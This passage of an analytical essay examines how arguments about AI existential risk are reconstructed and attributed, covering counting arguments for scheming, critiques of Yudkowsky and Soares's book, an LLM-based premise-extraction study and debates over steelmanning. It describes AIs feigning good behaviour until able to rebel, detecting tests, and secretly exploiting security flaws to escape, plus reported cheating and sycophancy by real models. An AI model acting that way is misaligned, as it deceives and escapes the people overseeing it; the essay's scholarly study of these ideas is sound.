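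So Belrose and Pope were right that someone had made roughly this argument, and the talk would have been a better source for their opening quotation. Citing it would not have ended the dispute, because Hubinger said they had misunderstood him as well. He told them they would have "basically no chance" of passing his Ideological Turing Test. He granted that some people would make the simpler argument they had rebutted, but he didn't say who.

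Hubinger objected that they had counted functions, where a function is a complete list of what a network would do with every possible input. He said he counted the different ways of implementing a function, for example as a computer program. He illustrated this with a program that has to fit some points on a straight line. It can learn the rule for the line, or it can memorise the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. There is only one line, but many programs can produce it, because a short program leaves room for comments and other padding that do nothing.

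With some made-up numbers, suppose every program is 20 bits long. The rule for the line takes up 5 bits, and the other 15 can be anything. Suppose also that there are 100 ways to memorise the points, each of which takes up 15 bits and leaves 5 free. The numbers of programs are

line: 2¹⁵ = 32,768

memorising: 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200.

Functions that memorise outnumber the line by 100 to 1, but programs that produce the line outnumber programs that memorise by about 10 to 1. A counting argument like Hubinger's therefore need not predict overfitting, so the parody doesn't refute it.

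That doesn't show that more programs, or more settings of a real network, correspond to schemers. One of the essay's authors replied that this would be a substantive empirical claim and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks. He also said that under more realistic assumptions about training, the counting becomes hard to connect to something like deception.

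Part of this dispute was avoidable. Another participant told Hubinger that Belrose and Pope had written in a draft that both counting arguments fail because they count functions instead of ways to implement them. Hubinger replied that he would have been much happier with that version.

### "A more charitable interpretation"

Hubinger said that the counting arguments he liked "are and always have been" about implementations. The participant who had mentioned the draft asked how that could be true when Hubinger had said there was only one saint, meaning the Christ of the talk. The question is fair, because many different settings of a network produce exactly the same behaviour. For instance, one can rearrange the neurons in a layer of ten, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does. If Hubinger was counting settings, there should be an enormous number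 of Christs, not just one.

Hubinger answered that the text was the transcript of a talk in which he explained the argument at a very high level. He added that he had far more evidence about his own thinking than his questioner did. He conceded that he might have said something misleading in the talk, but insisted that he had never believed in counting functions.

The transcript gives Hubinger some support. He talks about bits, and he measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. But when someone in the audience asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or the network's parameters, he replied that he usually meant either the weights (the parameters that training adjusts) or the functions. He published that answer eighteen months before the dispute, so Belrose and Pope could reasonably read the talk as an argument about functions. Hubinger is still the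 best source on what he believed, and a loose phrase in a talk isn't enough to prove him wrong.

The commenter who had raised the strawman charge offered "a more charitable interpretation" of Hubinger's remarks about bits. Developers set a network's weights at random before training, and on this reading Hubinger was asking how many bits it takes to specify one group of those settings relative to others. A group that makes up an eighth of the possible settings takes three bits, and a smaller group takes more. This reading gives the counting a definite meaning without requiring all functions to be equally likely.

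The commenter's description of the talk is only partly right. Earlier in the talk, Hubinger cited research comparing trained networks with networks found by sampling random starting weights, so the idea was available to him. But he used that research to argue that the path training takes may not matter much. In the counting argument, he didn't mention starting weights, and he counted only one Christ. The commenter acknowledged most of this, saying that the presentation was sloppy, that the claim about one Christ was wrong in practice, and that there was "a recoverable argument here". In another comment defending Hubinger, the same person wrote that to get anywhere with the reasoning, "you'd have to reinvent the full argument".

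If readers have to reinvent the argument, they are no longer describing the one in Hubinger's 2022 talk. Their charitable version is a rational reconstruction and probably a better argument, but they can't use it to show that Belrose and Pope misread what Hubinger said.

One of the essay's authors thought the argument was most naturally read as counting functions, and that counting programs or parameters made the case for scheming much weaker. The author therefore claimed to be "attacking a steelman rather than a strawman". But Hubinger thought the version about functions was the worse one, and the parody works better against it than against his own version. Refuting the version about functions doesn't refute his unless someone also shows that his is weaker, which takes a separate argument.

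### A version credited to nobody

A LessWrong user who later reviewed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* took it to be arguing against the claim that an AI won't get the goal its developers trained for, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." The reviewer found those words on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The quotation is a kind of counting argument, but it is about unintended goals in general, and an AI can have an unintended goal without scheming.

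One defender of such arguments replied that most goals are misaligned on any reasonable measure. The defender disliked the term "counting argument" and said that Hubinger did too, and probably Carlsmith and Yudkowsky. But Hubinger and Carlsmith had both used the term for arguments they presented. The reviewer asked what the counting still contributed if some goals were much more probable than others. Steven Byrnes, another LessWrong user, answered that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to vary. After reading Byrnes's comment, the reviewer lowered their score for the essay from a grudging +9 to +1.

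In May 2026 another LessWrong post restated the argument to criticise it. In this version, a superintelligent AI's goals will come from a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny part of that space is compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think that training selects strongly for that part, the AI is much more likely to end up with goals that lead to everyone's death. The writer introduced this as an argument "we might use" and credited it to nobody. The post links to Belrose and Pope's essay, but they were attacking counting arguments, so the link doesn't identify anyone who holds this one.

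The 2026 version also differs from Carlsmith's argument. He distinguishes the basic worry that most goals are misaligned from the counting argument for scheming. In the counting argument, training will narrow the field to AIs that get high reward, but most of those are schemers. The 2026 version is about the basic worry and contains no mention of an AI that pretends during training. It is closer to the argument from chance that people have drawn from the complexity of human values.

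The writer objected that many arguments about future AI "implicitly rely on something like a uniform prior", meaning an even spread of probability. The writer illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line between two points on the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that leaves the spread of probability unstated. Whether many people actually rely on an even spread is a historical question, and the writer quotes nobody who does.

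One commenter came close to claiming the argument as their own. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at something like 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, a number invented for illustration, and thought we can learn something from counting arguments. But they also said that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes those odds, and guessed that after training the odds might be about even. The writer of the post agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, and suggested that this might be a point of disagreement with Belrose and Pope.

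## Arguments pieced together from many speakers or from parables

Belrose and Pope could copy the steps of the counting argument from Carlsmith's report. Critics of other arguments have to piece them together first, because their proponents tell stories instead of listing premises, or each give only part of the case. In 2025, one group of authors extracted a thesis from a book full of parables, another built sceptical arguments from press articles, and a third used language models to look for premises in podcast interviews.

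### A thesis from a book of parables

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is fiction, and one of the book's three parts tells the story of an invented AI named Sable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that this storytelling makes it hard to tell what the book's premises are. Barnett had argued with MIRI about value specification in 2023, and he and his co-authors had since founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work. They had looked for a standard case for AI doom to respond to but could not find one, so they chose the book as the closest available.

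The thesis they extracted has two parts. The first is that if developers train future AIs by methods like today's, those AIs will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from ours. The second is that once those AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues' version is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, but not identical. A LessWrong review that shares the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes their thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Barnett and colleagues kept the condition about techniques but dropped the one about understanding. The dropped condition allows for people who understood AI much better to build a superintelligence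 safely. But Barnett and colleagues' claim about preferences is milder than the book's, because they limited it to current training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in one passage that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained".

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. thought the premises were easy enough to find and went through the book chapter by chapter. According to S.K.'s summary, the premises are that nobody can look inside an AI and work out why it does one thing and not another, and that its goals match, at best, what training rewarded, which may not be what its makers wanted. The summary also includes the premises that those goals are hard to predict and won't include human flourishing, that the AI would win a conflict with us, and that nobody has a good way to test a solution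 in advance. S.K. could draw a usable list from the book, so the parables can't have hidden the premises completely.

Deciding how much the argument depends on each story is harder. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story with caveats, as only an example of how disaster might happen. Showing that Sable's plan wouldn't work would therefore not refute their thesis.

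The comparison with evolution matters more. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that it will be similarly hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, changes every part of the network directly, so they expect it to give developers much finer control. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay replied that in practice developers choose only a rule for scoring and adjusting the network, and that this rule is simple enough to fit into DNA.

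S.K.'s version of the premise, that goals at best match what training rewarded, doesn't mention evolution. If the comparison with evolution is only an illustration, refuting it doesn't refute the premise. But Barnett and colleagues had good reason to treat it as evidence, since they found almost no empirical research in the chapter that makes the main case for misalignment.

### What "alien" means

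In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real AIs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT becoming sycophantic after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They present these as evidence that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are recognisably human, so the list fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

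That is a good objection if "alien" means unlike anything human. But Yudkowsky and Soares contrast their theory with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, and Grok's outburst counts against the latter even if it was humanlike. The critics still have a point, because an AI with broadly human drives might want people to survive, and none of the six examples rules this out. S.K. offered a better example of a strange drive, GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona, but it is not among the six that the critics quote from the supplement.

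Barnett and colleagues also called the theory unfalsifiable. They thought its most natural prediction was that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But they supplied this prediction themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares describe present AIs as too weak to succeed, and S.K. points out that a model that tried to destroy humanity now would gain nothing.

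The critics' complaint is stronger when it concerns friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's friendly words are "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside it, because its makers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the cookies he brings to the office, on the grounds that many different goals could lead someone to share food. The parody is effective against the book's remark that many different goals could make an AI act nicely, but it leaves out the book's point about training, since nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies.

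A small calculation shows what Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say. Suppose an AI with good goals behaves well in 99% of conversations, and one with bad goals in 97%, because developers trained both to be friendly. One bad conversation then favours bad goals by

0.03 / 0.01 = 3 to 1,

while one good conversation favours good goals by only

0.99 / 0.97 ≈ 1.02 to 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares can treat Grok's outburst as much stronger evidence than a polite reply, but a polite reply is still some evidence of good goals. If each conversation were an independent test, a hundred good ones in a row would favour good goals by nearly 8 to 1. "Not very much evidence" is compatible with this, and "unfalsifiable" is too strong a description of their position. They could have avoided that charge by saying how much good behaviour, and of what kind, would change their minds.

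### Whether the argument needs a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, while after it the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try.

Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line, since most technologies develop gradually. They argue that people will be able to find and fix problems along the way unless AI goes "instantaneously" from too weak to resist control to strong enough to destroy humanity. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world.

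The book does draw the sharp line, but the passage the critics quote doesn't describe an instantaneous jump. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI might improve slowly. They answer with a story about someone who tries to enslave unfriendly dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once they are mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Yudkowsky had also told Hanson in 2008 that his core argument could survive a slower takeoff. The critics therefore added the premise of a sudden takeoff themselves. Since they also quote the dragon story, the best reading of their claim is that the argument fails without a sudden takeoff, whatever Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

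That is a fair kind of claim, but it needs defending, because AI can cross a threshold without a jump in capability. A girl who grows a few centimetres a year still overtakes her mother on some particular day. Slow growth does help Barnett and colleagues, because it narrows the gap between the strongest AI that anyone can safely test and the first one that could win. If each model is 5% more capable than the one before, the last test should be a better guide than if each is ten times more capable.

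The dragon story suggests a reply. The dragons turn on their owner because rebellion has become worthwhile for them, not because they have suddenly grown. An AI that could tell whether it would win might behave perfectly at 99% of the strength it needed and rebel at 101%. S.K. states the premise this requires, which is that advanced AIs will know when people are testing them and whether they could take over. The argument depends much more on something like this premise than on speed, so critics would do better to attack the premise.

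Barnett and colleagues rightly say that imaginary dragons aren't evidence. Their own evidence is that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched for problems and patched them. But all of that happened before the gap, when Yudkowsky and Soares agree that testing is possible. S.K. replied with a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which an invented company improves one model after another and fails to notice that a model has become misaligned. The scenario makes the worry easier to picture, but it is another invented story, which is what Barnett and colleagues objected to.

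### Improving the argument or replacing it

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wished that Barnett and colleagues had strengthened the argument before refuting it. The commenter was fairly convinced by the case for AI doom but thought the book had presented it badly. They preferred a version they attributed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos. In that version, an AI's preferences needn't be alien, because a superintelligence would be disastrous if it pursued anything short of what humanity collectively wants, which nobody can define.

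Another commenter answered that there is "a fine line between steelmanning people's views and creating new views" that merely resemble them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI's preferences will be alien, so an argument without that claim is a different one, which they might well reject. The first commenter had already argued that because the critics were answering the case for doom in general, they should have drawn on several texts to find its best form.

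They were asking for different things. A reviewer of the book has to address its premise about alien preferences. Someone who wants to know whether AI is likely to kill everyone should drop a weak premise if the argument works without it. Barnett and colleagues criticised the book's methods at length and also drew conclusions about which future risks are plausible. They can fairly say that the book lacks evidence, but to show that the danger itself is implausible, they would also have to answer the version of the argument without alien preferences.

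They also claimed that Yudkowsky and Soares have consistently presented new evidence as compatible with their old theories, either by reinterpreting their earlier statements or because those statements were too vague to exclude anything. They quoted no old text to support this claim. Another possible explanation is that some of the old claims were about AIs far more capable than any that exist yet. Yudkowsky's 2016 remarks on how goals fail under very strong optimization were about such AIs.

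### Sceptical arguments from the press

Swoboda and colleagues had the opposite problem. They wanted to examine the case against worrying about existential risk, but found it mostly in opinion pieces, interviews and social media posts. They built three arguments out of this material, without attributing the premises to any of the people they cited. One of the three, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, runs as follows:

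1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, developments would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build such an AI, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they develop a fully automated economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons, and whether they can shut it down if it becomes a threat.
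3. Whenever people reach a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can keep superintelligent AI from destroying humanity by making the right decisions at these points.

None of the sceptics Swoboda and colleagues cite makes the whole argument in the passages they use. The first checkpoint comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The next three come from Blake Richards and his co-authors, who argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve us for as long as it needed us to provide its energy and chips, and that the world is far from a fully automated economy. The off switch comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues add in a footnote that by 2023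 Schmidt was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly through misuse.

This matters when Swoboda and colleagues evaluate the argument. They object that people who rely on the later checkpoints underestimate a superintelligence, which by definition would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might, for instance, earn its own money on financial markets or sway public opinion with convincing fakes. If the objection is right, it counts against Richards and Schmidt but not against Pinker, whose advice applies before there is a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues do separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence from those that come after it, but a reader who remembers only that the argument failed could easily think the objection refuted Pinker too.

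In another of the three, the Argument from Human Frailty, Swoboda and colleagues add a premise that makes the argument easier to attack. The commentators they cite mostly say that hype, carelessness and misuse are more urgent dangers than a power-seeking machine. But the first premise of the reconstruction is that human frailty is a *necessary* condition of any existential risk from AI, and Swoboda and colleagues then object that some risks might arise without it. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict someone who said only that misuse is more urgent. For the danger of a rogue political actor, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could warn freely about AI. He would be surprised to see his words used to support the conclusion that AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources.

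The Distraction Argument bundles claims in a similar way. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians steering legislation the same way. Swoboda and colleagues answer the last of these partly by noting that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks politicians are neglecting present harms, but it doesn't address a complaint they cite from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, that the people warning of existential threats often invest heavily in AI companies.

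### Premises extracted by language models

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to reconstruct arguments on a much larger scale. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, where leading AI researchers and executives often talk for two or three hours. Their sample ran to April 2025 and included 463 transcripts with 408 speakers. They took 80 of the transcripts from the podcast's website and produced the other 383 with transcription software.

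The language model GPT-4.1 first divided each transcript by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each summarised what the guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and GPT-4.1 combined the summaries. The models then turned each summary into "reasoning chains", each with a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. They labelled every premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or moral, and as explicit or implicit. Finally, they compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root divergence", the earliest disagreement that didn't depend on another. The 2025 version of the study covers 1,130 conclusions, and a revision from September 2026 covers 1,943.

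They define an implicit premise as one that is logically necessary to get from what the speaker said to the conclusion. But there is usually more than one way to fill a gap. Suppose a guest says that robots are getting cheaper, so many drivers will lose their jobs. The missing premise might be that companies always choose the cheapest option, or only that most haulage companies will. The guest may have thought of neither. Historians of philosophy would call this rational reconstruction, with the models supplying the implicit premises. About 96% of the chains in the 2025 version contain at least one implicit premise.

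Two human reviewers checked 200 chains. They found no invented content, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. In a check of earlier output, 11 of 109 results were only partly satisfactory. These numbers are encouraging, but the reviewers compared the chains with the summaries, not the transcripts. If a model's summary misrepresented a guest, the chain could match the summary and still be wrong about the guest.

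Truong and colleagues also report that when the two working models compared chains about existential risk, they found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location in the chains 60% of the time. This agreement is useful evidence that the procedure is stable, but it can't show that the premises are accurate, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Errors can also multiply. In the 2025 version, 26 optimistic chains and 43 pessimistic ones about existential risk give

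26 × 43 = 1,118 pairs,

of which 1,072 contained a disagreement. A mistake in a single optimistic chain would therefore affect 43 comparisons. The large number of pairs makes the results look more certain than 69 chains can make them.

One of the main findings is that people who disagree about existential risk rarely disagree about values. Moral premises made up about 15% of the premises in these pairs but only 1% of the root divergences. But speakers had left more than 90% of all moral premises unstated, so the models had written most of them. For the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, they added "Humanity being destroyed is bad", with a confidence of 100 out of 100. He surely agrees, but if models give every speaker the same obvious values, they won't find much moral disagreement. Truong and colleagues can reply that their revised study found such disagreement elsewhere,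 especially over whether AI companions are a good substitute for people.

### Checking the premises

The chain for the economist Paul Krugman includes some of his words, so a reader can see how his position changes along it. Krugman connected universal basic income with "this belief that the robots are going to take all of our jobs". The models recorded that he didn't see this happening, and that he might reconsider basic income if it did. They then added an implicit premise that the belief is false. When they compared him with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the premise became a denial that robots will take all jobs in the future. Krugman may well believe that, but the denial is firmer than saying he doesn't see it happening. It also doesn't contradict Lee, who predicted a rapid rise in job losses after about five years, not the loss of every job.

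The chain for the AI researcher Yann LeCun contains premises about what other people think. One is that "AI doomer" scenarios assume an uncontrollable superintelligence will emerge suddenly, and another is that they assume intelligence inherently leads to domination. The models labelled both premises factual, the first explicit and the second implicit. "Factual" here means only that the speaker treats something as a fact, so the labels may be right about LeCun. But both premises are wrong as descriptions of Yudkowsky and Soares. The dragon story is an explicit denial that speed matters much, and the AI in their thesis kills people as a side effect of wanting something else. In Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, too, power is a means to other goals. Anyone who quoted these premises as facts about "doomers" would be repeating LeCun's reading of his opponents.

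The revised study compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who gave a separate interview. The models concluded on Andreessen's side that existential risk arguments are unfounded speculation because they contain nothing testable and contradict themselves. They extracted from Yudkowsky's side an account of how an AI might escape. In this account, developers train AIs on internet-connected computers, and a clever enough AI could find security flaws and would use them secretly instead of asking people for help. Once on a less controlled set of computers, it could improve itself until it was able to kill everyone.

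The models found four disagreements between the two men and classified two as roots, namely whether the arguments have testable content and whether they are coherent. Truong and colleagues conclude that the dispute is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. That seems right about Andreessen, whose complaint is much the same as Barnett and colleagues' complaint about the book.

Yudkowsky was less clearly on the other side of that dispute. The models described his scenario as "specific, testable", but a scenario can be specific without being testable, and this one includes an AI that hides its escape. A coherent account of an escape also doesn't answer a charge of self-contradiction, unless the charge was about that account. Andreessen could accept that an AI able to find security flaws could reach the internet, and still think that no such AI will want to. The models had to find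 points of conflict between men who were not answering each other, and may have made the conflict more direct than it was.

### Speaking for a group

Barnett and colleagues admit that no single text represents everyone who works on AI safety, but they treat the book as the best available substitute. Even a sympathetic LessWrong post, *Book Review*, accepts only that if anyone builds a superintelligence under present conditions, everyone "(probably)" dies. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree much less that this would mean extinction. She thinks these differences matter because they lead to different plans for research and policy. The two commenters who disagreed about steelmanning agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute the whole community.

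Combining many people's views doesn't automatically solve this problem. Imagine three sceptics and an argument with three premises. Ann accepts the first and second, Ben the first and third, and Cara the second and third. Each premise has majority support, but nobody accepts the argument. The same thing happens in larger groups. If 70% of people accept each of five premises, and accepting one makes nobody more or less likely to accept another, then the share who accept all five is

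0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Swoboda and colleagues avoid this mistake with individuals, but they say they believe their three arguments are the most popular ones against existential risk. Their examples don't establish this claim about a group. They show that each checkpoint has at least one supporter, but not whether many people would endorse the whole list.

Truong and colleagues' broadest claim is that disagreements about existential risk reflect two outlooks. In one, AI is something people design and can control, and in the other, it develops in ways nobody fully foresees. To reach this claim, they had models reduce 518 causal disagreements to 63 questions, then grouped the questions by hand into 12 themes. The contrast helps organise the debate, but a guest who took the pessimistic side on one question need not have taken it on the other 62.

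The revised version's lists for jobs and relationships are better supported, because they show how many guests gave each line of reasoning. Five guests argued that AI companions will replace human partners, and four argued that losing work will take away people's identity and sense of purpose. Many of the other entries come from only one guest each.

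## Rules for stating and attributing another person's argument

Many disputes about AI risk began when someone stated an opponent's view in words the opponent rejected. Bensinger proposed a rule against this in 2022, the year before he answered Barnett. Critics of his rule think people should worry less about what their opponents believe and more about whether those beliefs are true.

### The person or the conclusion

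Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, recommends that people who disagree try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests. By this he means they should be able to describe each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, whether or not they can imitate each other's jargon. He thinks steelmanning is useful for coming up with new arguments but is a poor habit in most conversations.

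His main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. If we replace someone's mistaken belief with a better one, we may not notice the mistake, and we will find it harder to understand why that person acts as they do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views.

Bensinger also quotes a 2016 comment in which Yudkowsky explains when it is fine to replace an argument. A listener can say that he rejects the speaker's reason but accepts the conclusion for a reason of his own, as long as he is ready to hear that the original reason matters for what comes next. For example, a listener who agrees that advanced AI is dangerous, but only because terrorists might use it, will think that keeping it away from terrorists solves the problem. Someone who fears the AI itself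 will disagree.

Bensinger dislikes the word "charity" even more. People use it to mean working out what someone thinks, improving on that view, or being friendly, and these aims can conflict, since the accurate reading is sometimes the less plausible one. He admits that the vagueness is useful because it lets people abandon a false view with less embarrassment, by saying they had meant the more charitable version all along. But anyone who later wants to know what they first believed will have to disregard that claim.

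Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), he writes that he usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's models of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning to do so is worth his time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as someone who holds his views before they criticise him, because then he would hear about fewer of his mistakes. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns nothing by rebutting the original. He compares repairing a criticism to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

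The comparison works for Davis's question, because a program only needs to run properly. But a programmer who fixes a colleague's code doesn't claim that the colleague wrote the fixed version. Attribution matters when the conclusion is about a person. For example, Barnett argued that MIRI's authors should have changed their minds, and to show that, he had to know what they had thought.

Davis asks people to repeat his view back to him when he suspects them of persistently distorting it. He concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning an argument make it worse. One critic of the counting argument claimed to be attacking a steelman, but Hubinger considered it the weaker version. Davis sensibly recommends the Ideological Turing Test in such cases, but the person who needs the test already feels sure he has improved the argument.

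In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that in 2008 "the community wisdom" on LessWrong was to fix opponents' arguments for them, but by 2017 it was to stop. His evidence for 2008 is a remark by Steven Kaas. For 2017, he quotes Yudkowsky telling people to stop "steelmanning" others, but leaves out the exceptions Yudkowsky had allowed in 2016. Kaas and Yudkowsky may simply have disagreed, so these quotations don't show that the community changed its mind.

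### Saying which one you are doing

The post *In favor of steelmanning* (jp, 2023) suggests a compromise. It recommends that people try to understand each other during a conversation in the way an Ideological Turing Test requires. Afterwards, in private, they can do what they like with the ideas. Anyone who presents a steelman, which jp compares to fan fiction, should tell others that it is their own spin.

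In jp's example, a friend recommends getting a dog to someone who is feeling sad and doesn't much like dogs. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, which isn't persuasive, but also says that a dog makes the house feel less empty. That turns out to be a good reason to get a cat, so jp keeps one of the friend's premises and changes the conclusion. One commenter said this was almost the opposite of what they called steelmanning, which was to keep the conclusion and find assumptions that make it follow. Both can be useful, but if someone says only that they have steelmanned the friend's argument, we can't tell which part of it is still the friend's.

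Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, described another use in the comments. A critic points out that an argument relies on a false assumption, shows how to do without it, and then shows that the argument still fails for a different reason. Miles said this was neither nice nor truth-seeking, and that the critic should make real repairs rather than just pretend to. This may be too harsh, because if the repairs are real, the critic has shown that the argument's failure doesn't depend on its author's careless wording.

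The advice to say which one you are doing resembles Rorty's advice to do both kinds of reconstruction separately, and Kripke's practice of labelling his reading as his own. Passing an Ideological Turing Test mostly serves historical reconstruction, and steelmanning mostly serves rational reconstruction. But the test is about what people think now, so someone could describe Yudkowsky's present opinion of the paperclip example perfectly and still misdescribe what he wrote in 2003. The usual definition of the test also requires the statement to be as persuasive as a real supporter's, whereas a historian has to report a muddled argument as muddled.

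A steelman can also be historically accurate, but its writer can't know this without confirmation from the original author or evidence from the text.

A commenter on Davis's post asked how anyone can steelman ideas they don't understand. Someone who doesn't understand an argument can still build a good one for the same conclusion, but they can't claim to have improved the original.

### Testing whether people understand each other

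The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ideological Turing test*. LessWrong's entry *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his design, in which Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones. A reader who guessed at random would pick out the impostor one time in six, so an impostor does well if readers can't beat that rate.

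Researchers have since run simpler versions of the ideological Turing test. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, recruited 1,200 people on opposite sides of three divisive topics in the UK to measure how accurately they represented their opponents' arguments. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that members of both US parties could pass. In that study, 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 political statements, some sincere and some written by members of the other party pretending to hold those views. They guessed which were which, and earned up to $4 for guessing well.

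These results are encouraging, but someone could pass as a Democrat by writing a convincing statement from familiar phrases, without knowing why any particular Democrat holds the view. The person who holds a view is a better judge of whether it has been attributed correctly. Soares offered Barnett several paraphrases of Barnett's argument, and Barnett chose the closest. They learned more from this than a panel of readers could have told them.

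An exercise close to an Ideological Turing Test on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. Eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and eleven who were worried about one debated the subject online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, they all listed the three arguments they thought were best from each side.

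The lists matched fairly well. For example, both groups wrote that sceptics think killing everyone would be hard and that many things would have to go wrong first. But the sceptics were much more likely than the worried group to include the argument that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are improbable. That argument makes sense to someone who thinks the danger is improbable, but most of the worried participants did not think so and had less need of it.

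The exercise was not a full Ideological Turing Test, because nobody had to tell sincere statements from imitations. The organisers compared the lists themselves. They also asked for the *best* arguments, which is closer to steelmanning, since a participant could name the argument he found strongest even if his opponents rarely relied on it. Some participants said that the other side had misunderstood them.

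The two groups came to understand each other better but still didn't agree. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants said they had changed their estimates because of news about AI, not the debate. Davis could take this as support, since both sides had put a lot of time into understanding each other and were still far apart on the question they cared about. But they had at least learned that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

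### The iron man

Improving someone's argument can be unfair to a third person. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an improved version of an argument an iron man, by analogy with the straw man, and think that building one is sometimes a fallacy. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they accept that there are often good reasons to do it. We learn most from the strongest opponent, even if we have to invent one, and teachers help students by showing them what a rough idea could become.

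Their example of a harmful iron man is a blogger's defense of the Republican congressman Eric Cantor. In a television interview broadcast in January 2012, a journalist asked Cantor how his party could reject all tax rises when its hero, Ronald Reagan, had raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever done so. The blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that income tax rates were much lower after Reagan's cuts, and called the journalist dishonest. The blogger's claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, but readers who confused the two would conclude that the journalist had her facts wrong, when she had been right about what Cantor actually said.

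Aikin and Casey think it is a mistake to improve an argument in any of four situations:

- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Repairing it would take more time than people have, and they have more important things to discuss.
- Taking the speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments.
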